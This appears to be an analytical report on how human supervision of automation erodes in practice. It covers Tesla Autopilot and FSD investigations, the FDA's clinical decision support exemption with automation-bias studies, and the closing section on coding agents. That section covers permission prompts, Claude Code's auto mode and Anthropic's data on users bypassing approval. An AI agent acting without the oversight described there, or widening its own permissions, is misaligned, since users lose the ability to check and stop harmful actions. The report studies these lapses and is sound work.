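In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot, under the number 23V838. Its filing stated that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring, as Electrek (2024) reported. The repair was a software update that the cars downloaded. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

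- An optional way to switch Autopilot on with a single pull. With this option, accidentally overriding the steering also turns off the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
- Stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways.
- Closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on.
- A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera.
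- Larger warning text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

All five changes concern how the car interacts with its driver, and none restricted the roads on which Autopilot works or improved its response to obstacles. The recall was meant to bring the effective level of autonomy back down to the assured level. It left in place a system whose permissiveness NHTSA had identified as half of the problem, so the outcome depended on whether the new warnings changed what drivers did.

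On the day NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the software update worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. The count doesn't show whether such crashes had become rarer, since that depends on how far those cars had driven. When the agency's engineers tested the software with the cabin camera obscured, they found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began.

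The agency also questioned how permanent the changes were. The single-pull option was off by default in recalled cars, and a driver could switch it on or off in a menu, even while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring that follows activation. It had also released separate updates to address similar crashes, including crashes on wet roads. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA asked why the recall had not included these updates.

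By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure shows only how many cars have the new software. There is little public evidence on whether drivers now pay more attention. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, and in August 2024 NHTSA (2024) gave the company another week to submit part of the rest. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion by late 2026.

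### Drivers over weeks and months

Crash files leave out the trips on which nothing happens, a gap that studies of everyday driving can partly fill. In 2022 IIHS surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems, with samples of 200, 202 and 202 people (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, 2024). Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things such as eating or texting with the system on than when driving unassisted. The NTSB notes in its review of the research that they also believed doing these things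 was safer with the system on.

A survey of this kind records what drivers say about themselves at one moment, so it can't distinguish those who grew comfortable over time from those who were already comfortable when they bought the car. Following the same drivers from their first drive comes closer to measuring that change.

Researchers from IIHS and MIT's AgeLab studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that about half of Autopilot's alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the torque sensor to detect. Drivers responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 alerts escalated because the driver was too slow, and 16 of those continued until the car locked the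 driver out of Autopilot. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Drivers nearly always responded to the reminders within seconds, but the required response was a nudge of the steering wheel, which they could give without looking at the road. Drivers whose hands were already on the wheel would have learned that the alert depended on torque, not on what they were watching. The quick responses are therefore evidence that people learn to satisfy the check, but poor evidence that the check restores supervision.

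The lockouts are also a rough guide to what the recall's suspension rule could achieve. The other four lockouts came from three drivers, so none of them had more than two. If each lockout had counted as a forced disengagement, a limit of three would have suspended one driver out of 14. The recall also changed the warnings, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a penalty for ignoring alerts mainly affects the rare driver who ignores them, and doesn't affect anyone who answers each alert with a nudge and goes back to a phone.

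Some drivers are distracted from the start, rather than becoming so over weeks. Among people who drove cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks, two groups were more likely to be distracted later in the study than at the beginning. A third group was highly distracted throughout and often drove with no hands on the wheel. Design may explain some of this variation. The NTSB cites research in which newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led to considerably more distraction than older ones from the same maker. This is consistent with the earlier argument about rare errors.

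Other studies in the NTSB's review compared partial automation with manual driving, which EA22002 did not do. They found that with the automation on, drivers handled phones and other devices more, and both their average and their longest glances away from the road were longer. Ordinary driver inattention therefore does not fully explain inattention with Autopilot.

Whether less attention leads to more crashes is harder to measure. *Real World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Safety Consequences*, from the American research centre Safe-D, examined 235 safety-critical events in recordings of everyday driving. Driving automation was in use in 47 of them, and in 57% of those 47 people were misusing it, for instance by doing something else, using it off the highway or taking their hands off the wheel. This figure alone doesn't show that misuse raises the risk, because drivers may misuse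 the systems just as often on uneventful trips. In another 13% of the events, the automation neither reacted to the situation nor warned the driver, so the driver had to notice the problem unaided.

### Differences between makers

Differences between systems suggest that the car's design, as well as human nature, affects whether drivers keep supervising, so changing the design may help. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that works in a wide range of conditions. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors use words such as "assist".

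Autopilot also responded to the driver's steering differently from the other systems that NHTSA tested. It resisted a driver who tried to adjust the car's course, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The other systems gave way and then resumed by themselves. A driver whose steering switches the system off learns to leave the wheel alone instead of continuing to help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners that explored this idea. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while those of General Motors and Tesla stop centring the car. The NTSB cites further research in which shared steering made lane-keeping less precise but improved the driver's engagement. Drivers could feel that the system was imperfect, which discouraged them from relying on it too much.

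The 2022 survey fits this explanation better than the idea that strict monitoring is enough. Super Cruise, like Ford's systems, later met all of IIHS's requirements for alerting an inattentive driver, yet its users were the most likely to be comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Users of ProPILOT Assist, which shares the steering with the driver, were by far the least likely. Three systems are too few to settle the question, though, and different cars attract different buyers. Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving, which may explain its result. And drivers who are comfortable treating a car as self-driving may not actually do so, particularly in a car that tracks their eyes.

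BlueCruise shows why not to expect too much from any one design. The NTSB credits it for sharing the steering with the driver, tracking the driver's gaze and allowing hands-free driving only on mapped highways. But neither driver in the two fatal crashes was using the shared steering as Ford intended. The San Antonio driver had his hands off the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. The NTSB also criticised other parts of the design. For example, drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, and could set the speed-limit assistant to allow 20 mph over the posted limit.

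### When attention is not enough

The failures described so far happened because drivers were not watching. With Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver might watch carefully and still be unable to intervene. FSD drives on city streets as well as highways and handles traffic lights and turns. Tesla classes it as Level 2 and requires the driver to be fully attentive at all times.

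In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into about 2.9 million cars with FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. The agency wants to know whether such manoeuvres, when unexpected, "forestall the driver's supervision". In at least some incidents, the car stopped completely at a red light and then set off while the light was still red. A driver who sees the car stop has good reason to believe it has recognised the light. When it moves, the driver has to notice, realise that the light hasn't changed and brake before the car reaches the crossing traffic.

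The catch rate therefore has two components. Let *a* be the share of the system's errors that occur while the driver is paying attention, and *r* the share of those that an attentive driver can correct in time. If drivers who aren't paying attention catch nothing, then

c = a × r.

Suppose that drivers are attentive for 95% of errors and can correct 95% of the ones they see. They catch about 90%. If an update brings manoeuvres so sudden that drivers can correct only 60% of the errors they see, the catch rate drops to 57%. Driver monitoring can't raise it above 60%, because monitoring only affects attention. These drivers are still supervising, and their behaviour still matches the assured level, but for the second or two that matters, the car drives without effective supervision, which the assurance was supposed to exclude.

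The evidence for this is still preliminary. Many of the reports are drivers' complaints, and a driver who failed to react has an interest in describing the manoeuvre as sudden. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that a fault there was repeatable, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with it. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation, including whether the car had classed the driver as attentive. The answers would begin to separate a from r.

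A second investigation concerns what drivers know about the system's limits. FSD relies entirely on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The analysis now covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*, and Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents.

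In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or "that they were responsible for intervention". A driver who has rarely had to intervene during months of clear weather may come to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the system can see the road. A timely alert would then matter a great deal, even in a Level 2 product. Warning the user of such conditions in time is a Level 3 task, so one could object that NHTSA is holding a Level 2 product to a Level 3 standard. But that objection assumes that drivers keep supervising the system, which the crashes call into question.

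The same letter asks Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Those figures would supply part of the denominator missing from EA22002, so investigators could calculate crash rates for each mode. They would still need to adjust the rates for road type and conditions, and they would not know how many errors drivers had corrected.

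Crashes with FSD engaged can also have causes other than over-reliance. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm this, but the car's data showed that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". If the findings hold, he had relied on the system too little, and counting the crash as a lapse of supervision because FSD was engaged would misstate its cause.

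The same caution applies to newer cases. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) used partly redacted federal records to describe further deaths. Without data on the pedals, steering and driver's gaze, an entry marked "engaged" can't show whether the driver had stopped watching, had no time to react or had taken over from a system that was working.

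## Clinicians who come to rely on software advice

In American medicine, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on the clinician's intended role, much as a car feature's SAE level depends on the driver's. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to review the reasons for the software's advice and must not be meant to "rely primarily" on it. Makers can sell qualifying software without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The law sets the assured level for these products, and often the only assurance is the maker's own judgement that the product meets the criteria.

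### The four criteria

The FDA explains its reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and doesn't bind anyone. To stay outside device regulation, a software function has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
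3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients remains a device.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The first criterion keeps software that reads mammograms or colonoscopy video under regulation, whatever the clinician's role. The fourth concerns supervision, and the FDA recommends providing four kinds of information to meet it. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, users and patients. It should say what data the software needs and how to obtain them. It should describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether the test data resemble their own patients. The output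 should show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It lists the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor could follow the reasoning from the record to the recommendation and disagree with any step.

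The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. In its view, urgency increases this bias because the clinician has no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however good its explanations are.

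### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. The largest practical change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still considers a single specific output to fail the third criterion. But Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained for the agency in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can now use a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend one particular antibiotic without FDA review. The FDA would regulate the program if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

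The case for this change is reasonable, since adding worse options to the list helps nobody when a patient has only one sensible option. But a single recommendation is easier to rely on without thinking, because the clinician only has to accept it rather than choose from a list. The National Law Review pointed out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. Clinicians have a similar difficulty, since they may have to work through the case from the beginning to notice that the software has left out a good alternative.

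The FDA also moved automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of the third criterion to the fourth. Lawyers disagreed about how much this matters. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* interpreted the move as widening the range of uses that escape regulation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged. Covington's reading fits the FDA's examples better, because the new leniency towards single recommendations applies only to software that passes the fourth criterion. The leniency covers a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm about possible sepsis remains a device.

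Covington also noted that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". The FDA's examples treat a 24-hour prediction as time critical, but not a prediction of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. They classify decisions by medical urgency, but the time a clinician has also depends on the workplace. A doctor with a full waiting room may have two minutes for a decision that could medically wait a month. By the FDA's reasoning about automation bias, this doctor is likely to rely too much on the advice, yet the software stays exempt because its intended use is not urgent.

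### An exemption based on intent

Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the software to enable review and must not intend clinicians to rely primarily on its advice. Good documentation helps considerably in meeting both conditions, and the FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can follow it. Neither the documentation nor such testing shows whether clinicians read it in daily work.

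Doctors in a hospital might check the basis of every recommendation in the first month, but a year later accept nearly all of them without checking. They would then be relying primarily on the software, which the exemption assumes they won't do. The software would still be exempt, because its code, labelling and intended use haven't changed.

The reasons for assigning a car's level by design apply here too, but the label has greater consequences. A Level 2 car remains a regulated product, so NHTSA could investigate Autopilot when drivers stopped watching the road. Exempt software falls outside the FDA's device oversight, so it is largely up to makers and hospitals to find out how much clinicians rely on it. The US health secretary can reclassify a software function by ending its exemption, but someone would first have to notice that it was causing harm. The secretary must then find the function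 reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and issue a formal order after a comment period.

Drift can also affect software that the FDA has cleared. For example, a program might be cleared only to move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. The radiologist is supposed to read the remaining scans as carefully as before. If the radiologist starts to treat an unflagged scan as probably normal, they are using a sorting tool for diagnosis, even though the maker hasn't made any change that it would have to submit to the FDA. The clearance describes the intended use, so it can't show how often radiologists use the program this way.

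### Experiments with wrong advice

The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of advice will mostly use their own judgement. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave early reason to doubt this. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

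| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected, and even the very experienced ones corrected fewer than half. They had the mammogram in front of them, so they could have reached their own judgement each time. The reported results compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well these radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms with no suggestion.

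A study from July 2026 made that comparison. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, reports that the readers work for Britain's national breast screening programme and have a median of 14 years' experience.

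The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. An assurance based on the unaided rate would assume that readers miss 29% of these cancers, but in the experiment readers using AI missed 61%, about twice as many.

Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at these cases, with fixations falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. They may often have looked at the right place and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that nothing was wrong. That would resemble the way people need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare.

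On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, by contrast, the share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers concluded that makers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks on their own. The test was small, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, whereas screening finds a handful in every thousand women, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. Another 2026 study, from Milan, found a weaker effect. Radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

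These tools analyse images, so they can't qualify for the American exemption. A language model that gives a doctor diagnostic advice from a written case is closer to the kind of software that might qualify. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

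The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages include three unaltered cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the altered cases was about twice as large. Using the model was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

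The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, but it does show that training and free choice were not enough to stop errors getting through. It also used written cases, so the doctors did not interact with a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, a model made suggestions during simulated consultations, while the doctor was still asking questions. That study also reported signs of over-reliance.

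Sánchez (2026) reviewed this literature in *Augmentation or erosion?* and judged that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The experiments also provide little evidence about change over time. Dratsch's radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear. From the first day, some clinicians may therefore rely on advice more than the assurance assumed, without any gradual decline in checking.

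### Skills after exposure to AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed clinicians in routine work before and after AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible adenomas on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The study compared 1,443 examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after.

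The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that also included patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

If AI caused the fall, this is the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned of, and doctors will catch fewer of the tool's misses as its use spreads. But the study was observational, and the researchers acknowledge that something other than AI may explain the fall. The later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. According to Healthcare in Europe, the detection rate in examinations *with* AI was only 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the tool was introduced. Either the doctors' own searching had worsened by more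 than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. Doctors used to on-screen marks may instead have searched less actively when the marks were absent, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Either could lower the detection rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which happened. The study included only experienced doctors, so it doesn't show what happens to trainees who learn with the tool from the start.

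Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, suggested that regular use of AI may already have affected doctors in the comparison groups of randomised trials of AI. These trials have usually found that AI raises detection. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. If Mori is right, the trials compared doctors using AI with unaided doctors who detected less than they used to.

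### Clinicians who rely too little

Clinicians also disregard software. The most familiar example is overriding warnings about drug interactions. Someone who has dismissed many irrelevant warnings has a reason to dismiss the next one, even though it may be important. The software's effective level of autonomy is then below the assured level, because it contributes less to the decision than the assurance assumed. Even if the software is as accurate as its maker promised, its warnings prevent no harm when clinicians ignore them.

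Doctors can also underuse advice from language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that American doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so many doctors would have done better if they had relied on it more. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so how doctors use good advice may matter even more now.

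Some clinicians are more suspicious of advice when they know it comes from a machine. In double reading, which is standard in many European screening programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* replaced the first radiologist with AI. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with AI as the first reader as with a human. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

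Supervision can also work much as an assurance would assume. In the 2026 trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists using a medical model called AMIE reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers found that cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and that cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% leaves out errors that nobody recognised, but the result is still evidence against the idea that doctors accept whatever a model produces. Conditions were good for catching errors, however, because the cardiologists were working in their own field and assessing the model as part of a trial.

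The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the software presents its advice. In the Nottingham experiment, the same readers resisted false marks but overlooked cancers that the software had not marked. A hospital that measured only how often clinicians reject the software's prompts could conclude that they were properly sceptical, but it would not learn how they performed when no prompt appeared.

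### A transfer of work tested in advance

A health service can also deliberately give software more of the work and measure the result before adopting the change widely. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this for breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, unlike in systems that file low-risk cases automatically.

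The number of readings fell by 44%. If every examination in the comparison group was read twice, about 88% of those in the AI group must have been read only once. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to Sánchez.

More detections alone would not show that the transfer was safe, because the single readers might have been missing dangerous cancers while finding many small ones. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These are the errors that the remaining reader failed to catch. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

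| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The announcement on ecancer presented the first row as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That claim is too strong, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did show this. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

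These results may seem to conflict with the experiments in which readers missed cancers that AI had not marked, but both can be true. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI marks, *g* the increase in the reader's sensitivity for marked cancers, and *l* the decrease for unmarked ones. AI support then raises the total number of cancers found if

s × g > (1 − s) × l.

If an AI marks 90% of cancers, readers need to gain only about 4 percentage points on the marked ones to offset the Nottingham decrease of 32 points. If it marks only 70%, they need to gain about 14. A tool that misses few cancers can therefore improve screening even when its readers are poor at catching its misses. The benefit then depends heavily on the tool's accuracy, which may be lower in a new hospital than in the maker's tests. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already in clinical use. It found that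 the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Level drift could produce the same division of labour as in the MASAI trial, but without the trial's measurements. Suppose a clinic buys AI to assist both of its readers, and the second reader gradually starts agreeing with the software after only a glance. The clinic has in practice moved to single reading, but its records still show two readings per examination. Nobody chose which examinations were safe to read once, and nobody is comparing the later cancers with those in a control group. The clinic can't rely on MASAI's results, because in that trial the software picked out the examinations that still needed two careful readers.

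Radiologists may later come to rely too much on the software, even in a programme that follows the MASAI trial's protocol exactly. MASAI's results reflect any over-reliance during the trial, but enrolment lasted only 21 months. Single readers may grow less careful after several years with the software, and most examinations have no second reader to catch their mistakes. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the decline, but they can take two years to appear.

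## Users who stop approving what AI agents do

People often stop supervising an AI agent by changing a setting, and the developer can count how many have changed it. Other lapses in supervision can be harder to measure. For example, a radiologist who begins to glance at scans instead of reading them leaves little trace in a hospital's records. Most of the available figures concern coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer.

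### From approving actions to observing them

An agent consists of a language model and a set of tools, such as a file editor and a web browser. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a structured request called a *tool call*, for instance to delete a file. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next request. One session can go through this cycle hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

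A *permission prompt* pauses the cycle before the harness carries out a request. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it or, in many products, allow all similar commands from then on. The prompt doesn't show what the command will do, so a user who approves a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code it contains.

Many products also have a setting that turns the prompts off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Auto-Run in the coding tool Cursor and "YOLO mode" in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Users who turn the prompts off stop approving actions and take a role close to Feng and colleagues' observer, except that the user of a coding agent can usually still interrupt and redirect the work.

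Turning off approval prompts is not always level drift. Some users do it only inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent can reach little of value, and the developer may have tested the agent for that use.

### The developer's assurance

Developers release coding agents based mainly on their own tests, and the default settings are the clearest public sign of what role they assumed the user would play. These defaults differ even between similar products. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues compared, Anthropic's Claude Code asked before changing a file in the user's project, while OpenAI's Codex and Cursor did not.

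On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans to a mode in which a model takes the approver's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with the company's own attack tests, tests by two outside firms and an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic did not need a regulator's agreement, but it made the decision openly and gave its reasons, so this was a rise in the assured level rather than level drift. However, the evidence comes from a company that benefits when its agents run for longer without interruption.

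Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The assured level of autonomy therefore depends on the agent's task. Someone who keeps the new default while the agent reorganises a company's live database exceeds that level without changing any settings.

### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed public study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, six months before the default changed. It uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse only single actions in it because it can't reliably link them into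 sessions.

Anthropic measured supervision in Claude Code by *turn*, the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Claude Code users | Newer | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

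Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting, since Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at that time. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

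The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because faster models shorten turns and more ambitious tasks lengthen them. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that users were also giving the agent more autonomy. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

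In the API sample, Anthropic had its model Claude judge each tool call from its context. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Across all calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible.

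Anthropic's researchers checked these judgements by hand and found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares are probably lower. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have come from security tests rather than real work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the result to see whether it works. Supervision may develop differently in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

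Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. In a typical session, it took about five per instruction for a novice in the subject and 12 for an expert.

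By the time of the August announcement, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic. About half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A count of sessions with fully automatic approval therefore misses some users whose rules have nearly the same effect.

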